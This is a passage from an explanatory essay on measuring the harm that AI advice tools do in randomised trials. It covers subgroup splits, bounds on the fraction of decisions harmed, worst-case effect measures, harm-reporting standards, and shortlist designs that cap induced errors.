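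When results are split by person, the sample size is the number of people, however many cases each one worked through. The median study in the survey by Paskov and colleagues had 110 people. With one score per person, a study of that size can reliably detect an average effect of about half a standard deviation. It can reliably detect a difference in the effect between two equal-sized groups of people only if that difference is at least about one standard deviation, which would be very large.

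### When the user's questions shape the advice

The patients' stroke histories and mutations existed before anyone took a drug, but a chatbot's advice depends partly on what the user types. Whether the advice was right is therefore an outcome of the trial, so splitting the results by it can show an effect that doesn't exist.

Suppose half of a study's participants are strong and would get 90% of cases right alone, while the other half are weak and would get 50% right. Suppose also that the chatbot doesn't change anyone's final answers. Strong participants ask better questions, so they get correct advice 90% of the time, while weak participants get it 60% of the time.

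| Participants | Share who are strong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 50% | 70% |
| With the chatbot, right advice | 60% | 74% |
| With the chatbot, wrong advice | 20% | 58% |

Who received which advice explains both the 12-point drop in accuracy that wrong advice seems to cause and the 4-point rise that right advice seems to cause. This kind of bias can also make the harm look smaller than it is, for example if skilled people consult a chatbot only about their hardest cases and so receive more of the wrong advice.

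One remedy is to classify the cases before the trial by how often the model fails on them. Researchers write a few standard prompts for each case and run the model on each prompt many times. They then compare people with and without the chatbot on the cases where it usually fails, and separately on the cases where it usually succeeds. Each case's failure rate is the same for both groups, so randomisation still keeps both comparisons fair.

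This understates the effect of wrong advice, because some users will get a right answer on a hard case and some a wrong answer on an easy one. Take the invented assistant again, with G = 17 and L = 30. If users receive wrong advice on 70% of the high-failure cases and 5% of the low-failure ones, the trial will find

high-failure cases: 0.30 × G − 0.70 × L = −15.9 points

low-failure cases: 0.95 × G − 0.05 × L = +14.65 points

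Researchers who know the two shares from the chat logs can solve the equations for G and L. The solution is correct only if right advice and wrong advice each have the same effect on both kinds of case. This may not be true, because people tend to need more help on hard cases. The −15.9-point figure does not depend on this assumption.

Another remedy is principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002. It groups people by the advice they would receive if they had the chatbot, whether or not they actually have it. Write D(1) for that advice. The effect of interest is

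E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) = wrong]

Because D(1) doesn't depend on which group a person is assigned to, this fairly compares the same kind of people with and without the tool. But nobody knows which people in the unaided group would have received wrong advice if they had used it. In the example, 25% of participants with the chatbot receive wrong advice. Their counterparts in the unaided group could all be among the 70% who were right or all among the 30% who were wrong, so the data alone are consistent with an effect anywhere from −42 to +58 points.

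To narrow this down, researchers have to assume that people with the same measured characteristics would do equally well alone, whichever advice they would have received. If the study tested everyone's skill beforehand, researchers using this assumption would get the correct answer here. The people who received wrong advice were 20% strong and 80% weak, and an unaided group with that mix would score 58%, so the estimated effect is zero. If the study didn't measure skill, or measured it badly, some of the false effect would remain.

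Researchers can avoid much of the modelling by having every participant read the case and type a first question before randomly choosing who sees the chatbot's reply. They then know whether the first reply to each participant was right, even for those who never saw it. Later questions depend on what the chatbot said, so researchers should not use them to define the groups.

### Differences between people

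An average can hide opposite effects on different people, as it did in a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some owners a GPT-4 business adviser over WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. After five months, they found no average effect on business performance. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15% better with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

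The researchers measured performance before the trial, so this split doesn't have the problem just described. Their explanation for the result is less certain. It relies on the message logs, in which weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. But the questions owners asked were themselves part of their response to the adviser, and the comparison group had no logs. Still, someone offering such a service could act on the main result without knowing its cause, because past revenue and profit are available before anyone signs up.

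A split by person can also miss a difference that appears only when the advice is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians, 11 of whom had finished their medical training, judged whether children should be referred for an autism evaluation. Each read four real case histories, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis.

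| Clinicians | Without the software | With the software | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 65% (13 of 20) | 55% (11 of 20) | 69% (11 of 16) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Fully trained | 68% (15 of 22) | 59% (13 of 22) | 56% (9 of 16) | 67% (4 of 6) |

Accuracy was 10 points lower with the software among trainees and 9 points lower among trained clinicians, so training made little difference to the average effect. Splitting the results further by whether the suggestion was right shows that trainees followed every wrong suggestion, while trained clinicians rejected most of them. Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction (p = 0.031) and conclude that the software can help inexperienced clinicians when it is right, but that they are especially prone to over-relying on it.

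There are too few decisions to support much of this. The 0% comes from four decisions and is compatible with a true accuracy as high as 60%. If training made no difference, ten decisions would still split at least this unevenly about one time in thirteen. The interaction test also treats each decision as independent, although every clinician made two with the software. The benefit amounts to less than one decision, since trainees were right 69% of the time with correct suggestions and 65% of the time without the software.

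Only two of the cases had wrong suggestions, so anything unusual about either would affect the result. In one of them, the researchers had meant to remove every mention of the diagnosis but left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software's suggestion contradicted that sentence. Two of the six clinicians who saw the suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who worked without it. This comparison bears most directly on harm because both groups judged the same case, but their results differ by only one clinician's decision.

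Leroy and colleagues were right to classify each case by the software's initial suggestion, which did not depend on the user. Users could then move a slider that made the software stricter or more lenient, which could change the suggestion.

It is plausible that trainees follow wrong suggestions more often, since the mammogram experiment with planted errors found the same among inexperienced radiologists. But a study to confirm this has to compare two differences, so the factors for splitting the cases and splitting the people multiply. With 15% misleading cases and two equal groups of people, the study needs about 31 times (7.8 × 4) as much data as it would need to detect an equally large average effect. Making half of the cases misleading reduces this to 16 times, but people may become warier.

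### Differences between tasks

Some splits require comparing studies, because each study uses one kind of task. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination was worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It was worse by 0.27 in tasks that involved making a decision, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, but better by 0.19 in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of text.

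People working with AI made better decisions than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, so these figures don't show that AI makes people worse at decisions. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. The combination fell short of the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better than people. This means that people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

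The contrast between tasks is also weaker evidence than a split within a trial. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain on those tasks was not significantly different from zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was significant. Nobody assigned studies to tasks at random, so the decision studies may differ from the others in their participants, software or scoring methods. The meta-analysis is a good reason to expect different effects on different tasks, and to prespecify task type in a trial that covers several, but a hospital or company can't use it to predict what its own assistant will do.

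### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts much of this medical practice to AI. Researchers should name their subgroups and outcomes in advance, choose groups where there is a theoretical reason to expect a difference, and use interaction tests instead of testing each group separately. They should label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory, and say so if the study is too small for its planned subgroups.

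According to the guidelines, knowledge of AI and expertise in the subject are likely to make the most difference to how people respond. They recommend that researchers measure both before randomisation, including with a performance test, and then randomise within levels of each. In a study of 60 people, for example, this prevents chance from putting most of the novices in one group.

For new claims about AI's effects, they also ask for a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which raises the amount of data required by about 70%. Comparing the effects of right and wrong advice when 15% of cases are misleading would then take about 13 times as much data as a conventional test of an equally large average effect. Few teams could collect that much, so most findings about who is harmed will be exploratory, and a second study will have to confirm them.

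The guidelines call for the variance of individual effects, but researchers can't observe individual effects in an ordinary trial and can report only how much the effect varies between groups. The guidelines also list patterns of AI use among the subgroups to examine. How someone used the assistant during the trial is an outcome of the trial, so splitting results by it introduces the same bias as splitting them by whether the advice was right. Splitting by how much people had used such tools before the trial avoids this bias, and the guidelines call for that too.

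## Summary numbers that show the harmed cases

A study that splits its results by case and by person can produce dozens of estimates, but most readers will remember only one or two. Researchers therefore have to choose which numbers to report beside the average effect. The usual choices require different kinds of data, and several are easy to misread.

This section uses the invented assistant from the first section as its example. It is right on 85% of cases, where it raises people's accuracy from 75% to 92%, and wrong on 15%, where it lowers their accuracy from 65% to 35%. On average, it raises accuracy by 9.95 percentage points. Unless stated otherwise, the study compares people who have the assistant with a separate group who don't.

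### Effects on particular kinds of case

The simplest addition is the average effect for each kind of advice:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | advice right] = +17 points

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | advice wrong] = −30 points

Both require the correct answer and the assistant's advice for every case, in both groups. The −30 is easy to understand, but it is only a net figure. It also doesn't show how often the assistant misleads people, so it should appear beside the share of cases with wrong advice.

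Researchers can also report the effect in the worst-affected group:

min over groups g of E[Y(1) − Y(0) | group g]

Reporting the effect on the worst-affected group requires a list of groups, written before the study, and enough data on each one. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 10 points in each of ten groups, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest estimate will average about 2 points, and in one study in five the tool will seem to harm at least one group. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the data to find the worst-affected group and the other half to estimate the effect on it. But they can't find a harmed group whose members are spread across the groups on their list, as happened with the clinical subgroups in the gefitinib trial.

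### Quantile effects

When a study grades work on a scale, researchers sometimes compare the two groups at the same point in their distributions. The quantile effect at q is

Q₁(q) − Q₀(q)

where Q₁(q) is the score that separates the lowest share q of the assisted results from the rest, and Q₀(q) is the same for unassisted results. If the 10th percentile is 40 without the tool and 50 with it, the quantile effect at 10% is +10. It needs nothing except the scores in each group.

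It is tempting to read this as the effect on the weakest 10% of people. But the people at the 10th percentile with the tool may not be the ones who would have been there without it. In this invented example, three people's scores change in two different ways:

| Person | Score alone | Score with tool, version 1 | Score with tool, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 |
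| C | 80 | 90 | 70 |

In version 1, everyone gains 10 points. In version 2, A gains 50 while B and C each lose 10. The assisted scores are 50, 70 and 90 in both versions, so the average effect and every quantile effect are +10, even though the tool harms two of the three people in version 2.

Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, makes the same point with scores that follow normal curves. Let each curve have a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's score alone and the same person's score with the tool. The average effect on the worst-affected 10% of people is then

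average effect − 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ)

If the average effect is +0.5, the effect on the worst-affected 10% depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's scores with and without AI. On average, this group gains 0.5 when ρ is 1, loses 1.25 when ρ is 0.5 and loses about 2 when ρ is 0. Every quantile effect is +0.5 in all three cases. A trial with separate groups can't estimate ρ, because each person is scored either with AI or without it, never both.

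Quantile effects are even less useful for decisions that are only right or wrong. For the invented assistant, the quantile effect is +1 for q between 16.55% and 26.5%, the two groups' error rates, and zero everywhere else. If those rates stayed the same, the quantile effect would too, however many errors the assistant induced.

Low quantiles are useful to a hospital that wants fewer terrible reports, whoever writes them, because they can show whether the worst reports have improved. The economists Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge defended quantile effects by arguing that a policy-maker should choose between the two distributions of outcomes. Kallus replies that this suits a policy-maker choosing between lotteries, but that anyone concerned with fairness should worry about the individuals.

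### Bounds on the fraction harmed

The fraction harmed is the share of all decisions that are induced errors:

P(Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0)

An answer-first study can count the harmed cases directly. A trial with separate groups cannot, because each decision has only one observed outcome, but its results still limit how many there could be. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out these limits.

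For one kind of case, X, μ(X,0) is people's accuracy alone, μ(X,1) is their accuracy with assistance, and τ(X) is the difference, μ(X,1) − μ(X,0). An induced error is a decision that someone would get right alone but gets wrong with assistance. The rate of induced errors therefore cannot exceed the smaller of μ(X,0) and 1 − μ(X,1).

For the lower limit, consider 100 misleading cases in the example. People would get 65 right alone and get 35 right with assistance. Even if all 35 are among the original 65, the other 30 must have changed from right to wrong. In general, induced errors make up at least μ(X,0) − μ(X,1) of the decisions if accuracy falls, and at least zero if it doesn't. Averaging over all kinds of case gives Kallus's bounds:

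lower bound = −E[min(τ(X), 0)]

upper bound = E[min(μ(X,0), 1 − μ(X,1))]

Kallus proves that these are the narrowest limits the data allow, even with an unlimited number of participants. The upper and lower limits are equal only if, for every kind of case, people's results are completely predictable either with the tool or without it. The limits in the tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud come from the same reasoning.

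| Cases | Share of cases | Right alone | Wrong with advice | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without splitting | 100% | 73.5% | 16.55% | 0% to 16.55% |
| Advice right | 85% | 75% | 8% | 0% to 8% |
| Advice wrong | 15% | 65% | 65% | 30% to 65% |
| All, after splitting | 100% | | | 4.5% to 16.55% |

The results are consistent with no harm until they are split, which shows that at least 4.5% of decisions (0.15 × 30%) must be induced errors. For a chatbot, the cases have to be split by how often the model fails on each one, for the reasons given in the previous section.

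The split doesn't lower the upper bound, because it's still possible that every error people make with the assistant is one they would have avoided alone. To lower the upper bound, researchers need to split the cases by a feature that predicts whether people get a case right. Within each kind of case, the distance between the bounds is the smallest of four shares: right alone, wrong alone, right with assistance and wrong with assistance. If any of these is near zero, the bounds are close together.

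Suppose that 90 of the 150 misleading cases are easy and 60 are hard. People are right on 95% of the easy cases alone and 50% with advice, and on 20% of the hard cases alone and 12.5% with advice. Accuracy on all 150 is the same as before. But people can lose at most 12 right answers on the hard cases, because they got only 12 right alone, and at most 45 on the easy ones, because they get only 45 wrong with advice. The upper bound falls from 16.55% to 12.5%. In a simulation by Kallus, the range shrank from 0–50% to almost exactly 25% as the recorded features became more predictive.

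*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that four categories can be enough, rather than hundreds. The lower bound depends on whether assistance helps or hurts on that kind of case, and the upper bound depends on whether μ(X,0) or 1 − μ(X,1) is smaller, which makes four combinations. The difficulty is knowing which category each case belongs to.

Stronger assumptions narrow the estimate of the fraction harmed. If right advice never turns a right decision into a wrong one, the fraction harmed in the example is at most 9.75%. If wrong advice also never corrects an error, the fraction is exactly 4.5%. Researchers cannot test these assumptions in a trial with separate groups, and *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* treats conclusions that rest on them as unreliable. In studies of AI advice, unlike drug trials, researchers can add an answer-first group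 and see how often advice changes decisions in these ways.

Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people to examine a hypothetical switch from private to public counselling. About a quarter of people found work within six months under either programme, so the overall rates alone allow the fraction harmed to be anything from zero to about a quarter. When he also used each person's recorded characteristics, such as age, education and work experience, the lower bound on the fraction harmed and its confidence limit were both above zero. The switch would therefore have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found, although its average effect was slightly positive.

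The fraction harmed counts a trivial error and a fatal one equally. It also combines errors with different causes. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) proposes dividing the fraction into harm that a treatment causes directly and harm that it causes through an intermediate step. For an AI assistant, this could mean distinguishing between errors that people copy from the assistant and errors they make because they looked at less of the evidence, since the two kinds need different remedies.

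### Number needed to harm

Doctors often express a treatment's effect as a number of patients. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the reduction in the rate of bad outcomes, and the number needed to harm is 1 divided by the increase. The invented assistant has a number needed to treat of 1/0.0995, or one fewer error for about every 10 decisions. On misleading cases, its number needed to harm is 1/0.30, or one more error for about every 3.3 decisions. Both numbers require only the error rates in the two groups.

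The "one in 10" figure is the difference between the errors the assistant corrects and the errors it induces, which is 9.95% of decisions. The bounds above put induced errors at one in every 6 to 22 decisions, so corrected errors occur in one of every 4 to 7. Many readers will take "one in 10" to mean that the assistant helps with one decision in 10 and leaves the other nine alone, which would be true only if it never induced an error.

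These numbers are also hard to interpret when an effect is close to zero. In the Swedish mammography trial, the rates work out to about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened with AI. If we treat the control group's rate as fixed, the confidence interval runs from one fewer per 1,600 women, through infinity at the point of no effect, to one more per 3,200. The difference in rates is much easier to read, at 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.6 fewer to 0.3 more.

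### The worst-affected share of cases

Conditional value at risk is the average effect on the worst-affected share α of cases. Investors use the same measure to describe how much they would lose on their worst days. If every individual effect τᵢ were known, an evaluator could sort them and average the lowest 20%. The general formula, which also deals with ties, is

CVaR(α) = max over β of { β + (1/α) × E[min(τᵢ − β, 0)] }

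The best β is the cut-off between the worst-affected share and the rest. The formula starts from that cut-off and subtracts how far the worst-affected cases fall below it on average.

When decisions are only right or wrong, each effect is −1, 0 or +1, and the formula becomes

CVaR(α) = max{ −1, −(fraction harmed)/α, 1 − (1 − average effect)/α }

If α is smaller than the fraction harmed, the worst-affected share consists entirely of induced errors and the answer is −1. A larger α brings in decisions that the tool didn't change, which moves the answer toward zero. The last term applies when α is so large that the share also includes corrected errors.

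The published version of *What's the Harm?* has a sign error in the last term, which appears as 1 − (average effect − 1)/α. When α is 1, the worst-affected share is everyone, so the measure must equal the average effect. The printed term would instead give 2 minus the average effect, or about 190 points for the invented assistant. The proof in the paper's appendix leads to the version above, which does equal the average effect when α is 1.

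If between 4.5% and 16.55% of cases are harmed, the average effect on the worst-affected 20% of cases is between about −83 and −22.5 percentage points (−0.1655/0.20 and −0.045/0.20).

| Worst-affected share of cases | Average effect on them, in points |
|---|---|
| 5% | −100 to −90 |
| 10% | −100 to −45 |
| 20% | −83 to −22.5 |
| 50% | −33 to −9 |
| 100% | +9.95 |

Kallus points out that for right-or-wrong decisions, the average effect and the fraction harmed already give all the information in this table. The measure is more useful for graded outcomes, such as the nurses' ratings of concern, because a large loss then counts for more than a small one.

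With graded outcomes, researchers can start from the average effects on different kinds of case. Kallus proves that

CVaR(α) of the individual effects ≤ CVaR(α) of τ(X)

so the worst-affected cases do at least as badly as the worst-affected kinds of case. In the example, the worst 20% by kind consists of all the misleading cases and a few of the others, with an average effect of (15 × −30 + 5 × 17)/20 = −18.25 points. This is a weaker limit than the −22.5 above, because it doesn't use the fact that each decision is either right or wrong. A limit on how bad the harm could be requires information or assumptions about how much effects vary within each kind of case.

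In the French counselling experiment, the average effect of switching to the public programme was +1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But Kallus found, at 90% confidence, a group containing 56% of the job-seekers for whom the average effect was negative. This doesn't mean the switch would have harmed 56% of individuals, since many in the group would have had the same result either way. When he used only four characteristics (age, leaving school early, African nationality and living in the Paris region), he found no significant risk. A finding of no significant risk may therefore mean only that the researchers didn't record the relevant characteristics.

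A few large gains can also outweigh losses for almost everyone else. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) gives an example in which negative effects are beneficial and the average effect is −0.1, but the worst-affected 90% of people average +0.184, so the remaining 10% must average about −2.7. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) derives related bounds for the people who take up a treatment, which would suit a study of a chatbot that many participants never open.

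### Harms too rare to appear in the study

Some errors are so serious that even a very low rate matters, and a study may not contain any. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. If researchers see no dangerous doses in 300 prescriptions written with an assistant, the 95% upper limit is 1%. A hospital that writes 100,000 prescriptions a year could still have 1,000 dangerous ones. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 prescriptions without a dangerous dose. A single dangerous dose would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

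The right n is the number of chances for the harm to happen. If only wrong advice can lead to a dangerous dose and the assistant is wrong on 5% of prescriptions, the 300 prescriptions include only 15 chances. People might then act on up to about 20% of dangerous suggestions. Repeated cases add less to n than their count suggests. If 30 doctors each write prescriptions for the same 10 patients, and the danger depends mostly on the patient, n is closer to 10 than to 300.

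### Why keep the average at all?

Evaluators should not drop the average effect and judge tools only by the harm they do, because the average effect measures the total benefit if all errors are equally bad. Having no assistant gives a fraction harmed of zero, but choosing the least harmful option can make the total outcome worse, as it would with the treatment that saved ten people and killed two. The dispute over counterfactual harm is about whether induced errors deserve extra weight, and evaluators can report the number of these errors without taking a side.

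Another fair criticism is that the data are thinnest for the worst-affected cases. In Kallus's French analysis, the uncertainty grew as α shrank. Using the same data to find the worst-affected cases and to measure the harm to them also exaggerates that harm, for the same reason that the lowest of ten estimates is too low. Kallus therefore uses one part of the data to predict which cases are worst affected and another part to estimate the effect on them. If the prediction is poor, researchers will pick a group less badly affected than the true worst one. Apart from sampling error, this makes the harm look smaller, so a finding of harm remains credible.

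Choosing a measure after seeing the results is a more serious danger. A critic of the invented assistant could correctly report that the worst-affected 5% of cases lose at least 90 points, while a supporter could correctly report that the worst-affected 90% lose less than a tenth of a point on average. Researchers should therefore choose α, the groups and the definition of a serious error before they see the results. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. In *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) advise against reporting only harms above some threshold, such as those affecting at least 5% of participants, because researchers often choose the threshold afterwards.

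Even a range as wide as 4.5% to 16.55% is useful, because its lower end establishes that the assistant causes errors, which the average could not. The upper end is harder to act on. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) compares rules for choosing which patients should have a catheter placed in the heart, with the aim of harming no more than 2% of them. Rules based only on average effects exceeded that limit. The most cautious rules greatly reduced the harm but gave the procedure to far fewer patients. If a decision depends on where in the range the true rate falls, adding an answer-first group will help more than running a larger trial of the same design.

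### A model reporting table

The table below shows how a trial might report results for the invented assistant, with 1,000 independent decisions in each group. It uses expected values and treats the 15% share of wrong advice as known. In this hypothetical trial, the researchers defined a serious error in advance and saw none.

| Measure | Decisions per group | Alone | With advice | Result | 95% confidence interval |
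|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all cases | 1,000 | 73.5% | 83.45% | +9.95 points | +6.6 to +13.3 |
| Accuracy, advice right | 850 | 75% | 92% | +17 points | +13.6 to +20.4 |
| Accuracy, advice wrong | 150 | 65% | 35% | −30 points | −40.8 to −19.2 |
| Error rate, all cases | 1,000 | 26.5% | 16.55% | 0.62 times the rate alone | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Error rate, advice wrong | 150 | 35% | 65% | 1.86 times the rate alone | 1.45 to 2.38 |
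| Serious errors | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | None seen | At most 0.3% in each group |
| Fraction harmed | 1,000 | | | 4.5% to 16.55% | 2.9% to 18.5% |
| Average effect on worst-affected 20% | 1,000 | | | −83 to −22.5 points | −92 to −14 |

In the last two rows, the range under "Result" would remain even with unlimited data, and the wider range beside it also includes sampling error.

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials in medicine, and guidance by Junqueira and colleagues extends it to harms. Researchers should define harms in advance as carefully as benefits, and give the number of people analysed in each group and the size and precision of each effect. They should report both absolute and relative effects, and say so if they saw no harms. The table does these things. The paper would also have to explain how the researchers looked for unanticipated harms, which analyses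 were exploratory, and why they left any outcome out. Junqueira and colleagues also warn that combining mild and serious harms, such as headaches and migraines, can hide the serious ones, which is a good reason to give serious errors their own row.

However, the checklist was written for treatments whose harms are usually separate events, such as a bleed or a rash, that researchers can count in each group. With an AI assistant, the errors it induces are measured in the same outcome as the errors it corrects, so they cancel out. The checklist does not require the rows for wrong advice, the fraction harmed or the worst-affected 20%, so a trial of an AI assistant could satisfy every item and still report only that accuracy rose by 10 points.

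Many medical trials don't meet even the existing standard. Junqueira and colleagues examined reviews covering 522 trials and found that the share of trials reporting each item in the 2004 version of the harms guidance ranged from 9% to 69%. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* reviewed 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery and found that only 24% fully defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms, and 17% adequately summarised both in the abstract. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the main checklist.

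The abstract matters most because it is often the only part of a paper people can read without paying. For the invented assistant, two sentences would be enough: "Advice raised accuracy by 10 points overall but lowered it by 30 points on the 15% of cases where the advice was wrong. Between 4.5% and 16.55% of assisted decisions were errors that people would not have made alone."

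## Changing how advice is given and testing again

A hospital that sees the results in the model table can change how the tool gives advice instead of accepting or refusing it as it stands. The gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice both depend partly on how people receive it. The same software might do less damage if it offered a shortlist instead of a single answer, or gave no advice on some cases. Such changes usually lead to fewer corrected errors or take more of people's time, so an evaluator has to split the new version's results as carefully as the old one's.

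### A shortlist with a limit on harm

Some assistants show a prediction set, a shortlist of possible answers, and require the person to choose from it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes a way to keep the rate of induced errors from such a system below a chosen limit.

The shortlist comes from a classifier, a program that gives each possible answer a probability. The shortlist includes the most probable answer, plus any other answer whose probability is at least 1 − λ, where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30%, a blood clot 10% and asthma 5%. With λ = 0.8, the shortlist is pneumonia and heart failure. This may help a doctor who would have wrongly chosen asthma, but a doctor who would have correctly chosen the blood clot is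 now certain to be wrong. With λ = 1, the shortlist contains every answer, so the doctor is in effect working alone.

Harm here means an error induced by the system, so the average harm is the fraction of cases with such an error. Richens and colleagues' definition would start from decisions people make with a system already in use, whereas Straitouri and colleagues start from decisions people made alone and ask how those people would have done with the system. A hospital can therefore estimate the harm before exposing any patient to it.

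It still needs an assumption, because nobody sees both outcomes. Take two shortlists that both contain the right answer, one of which is part of the other. Counterfactual monotonicity is the assumption that anyone who would pick the right answer from the longer list would also pick it from the shorter one. The full list of answers is the longest of all, so anyone who is right alone stays right as long as the shortlist contains the right answer. Then

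fraction harmed = P(right alone, and the right answer is not on the shortlist)

Researchers can calculate this from unaided decisions alone. But the assumption could fail, for example if a short list draws a doctor's attention to a tempting wrong answer. No experiment can check the assumption, because it concerns what the same person would decide on the same occasion with and without the list.

Interventional monotonicity is a weaker assumption, which requires only that people are right at least as often with the shorter list. Researchers can test this by giving different people different lists. It puts the fraction harmed somewhere between the figure above and that figure plus

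P(wrong alone, and the right answer is on the shortlist)

The extra term is there because a group can do at least as well overall while some of its members do worse. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the two limits was often large.

To set the threshold, researchers collect n cases with known answers and people's unaided decisions. For each value of λ, they count the cases, k, on which the person was right but the shortlist would have left out the right answer. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, they can use any λ for which

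(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of induced errors. With 199 cases and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 9. With a limit of 1%, it can be at most 1, and with fewer than 99 cases no threshold passes. The guarantee is an average over all the samples of cases that researchers might have drawn, so the threshold from one unlucky sample can exceed the limit. It also requires future cases to resemble the ones in the sample.

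Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on photographs blurred with noise, which people sorted into 16 categories. One dataset contained 32,431 unaided decisions by 145 people, and another contained 194,407 decisions by 2,751 people using shortlists. The thresholds the method allowed usually kept harm below the limit, and were often stricter than necessary. Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. A limit of 1% ruled out the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

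An evaluator who sets such a limit therefore gives induced errors extra weight, and should report how much this lowers accuracy. The method also treats all errors as equally serious. Because it limits only the average, harm could still be concentrated in one group of patients.

### Harm limits over several rounds

People often question a chatbot before they decide, so its later answers can change their own. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents a framework in which a person proposes a set of answers and the AI then revises it. In that framework, the AI causes harm when it removes a right answer the person had listed. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to several rounds of conversation in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*.

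The user chooses a rule for when the AI must keep the right answer in its set. It could apply whenever the person's latest set includes that answer, for example, or only if the person has insisted on it for two rounds. A second rule covers right answers that the person has missed and the AI ought to supply. The system has a threshold for each rule, and a higher threshold lets more answers into the AI's set. After each problem it learns the right answer and updates the harm threshold, τ:

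new τ = max(0, τ + η × (E − ε))

E is 1 if the AI broke the harm rule on that problem and 0 if it didn't, ε is the permitted rate and η sets how fast the threshold moves. With ε at 5%, a failure raises τ by 0.95η and a problem without a failure lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 clean problems to undo one failure. After T problems, the share with a failure is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

If η is 0.1, the last term is 11 percentage points after 100 problems and 1.1 points after 1,000. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how people behave or which problems arrive, which is an advantage over a threshold set once in advance. But the system has to learn the right answer after every problem, which may take years in cancer screening. The 5% is also a share of all problems, so if people have the right answer on only half of them, the AI could drop it on 10% of that half.

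Noorani and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 people and 1,000 trials. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. An AI that had analysed a noisy version of the image then offered its own set of numbers. Participants saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, saw a second set from the AI and gave a final range. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the system with different limits.

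In a version with a 5% harm limit, people whose first range included the right number abandoned it 35.3% of the time if the AI had broken the harm rule, and 5.1% of the time otherwise. Some of this difference may be due to harder images, on which both the AI and the person were unsure. Comparing versions is fairer because participants were assigned to them at random. People abandoned right answers more often with a 30% harm limit than with a 5% one, though each version had only about 17 participants.

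The limit applies to the AI's sets, not to people's decisions. If the AI left the right number out of its set on 5% of the trials on which people began with that number, they would lose about 6.6% of their right answers (0.05 × 35.3 + 0.95 × 5.1), mostly on trials where the AI had kept the right number in. Without a group that looked twice without AI, we can't tell how many of those answers people would have changed anyway.

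### Arguments for and against each option

An assistant can also leave out the recommendation and present the arguments for and against each possible answer, in the hope that people will weigh the arguments instead of accepting or rejecting a verdict. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested such an "evaluative" assistant on reporting illegal posts to an online platform, a task that European Union law gives to ordinary users.

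The 450 participants, all in Germany, looked through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal, and had to say which provision of German law each illegal post broke. A third of the participants worked without AI, a third had an assistant that recommended one provision and gave a reason, and a third had the evaluative assistant. For each participant with AI, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the evaluative assistant was wrong, it gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

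| | Recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point improvement under AI error is large and well established. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was close to the right one, and much smaller when it was unrelated to the post, an error people spotted more easily anyway.

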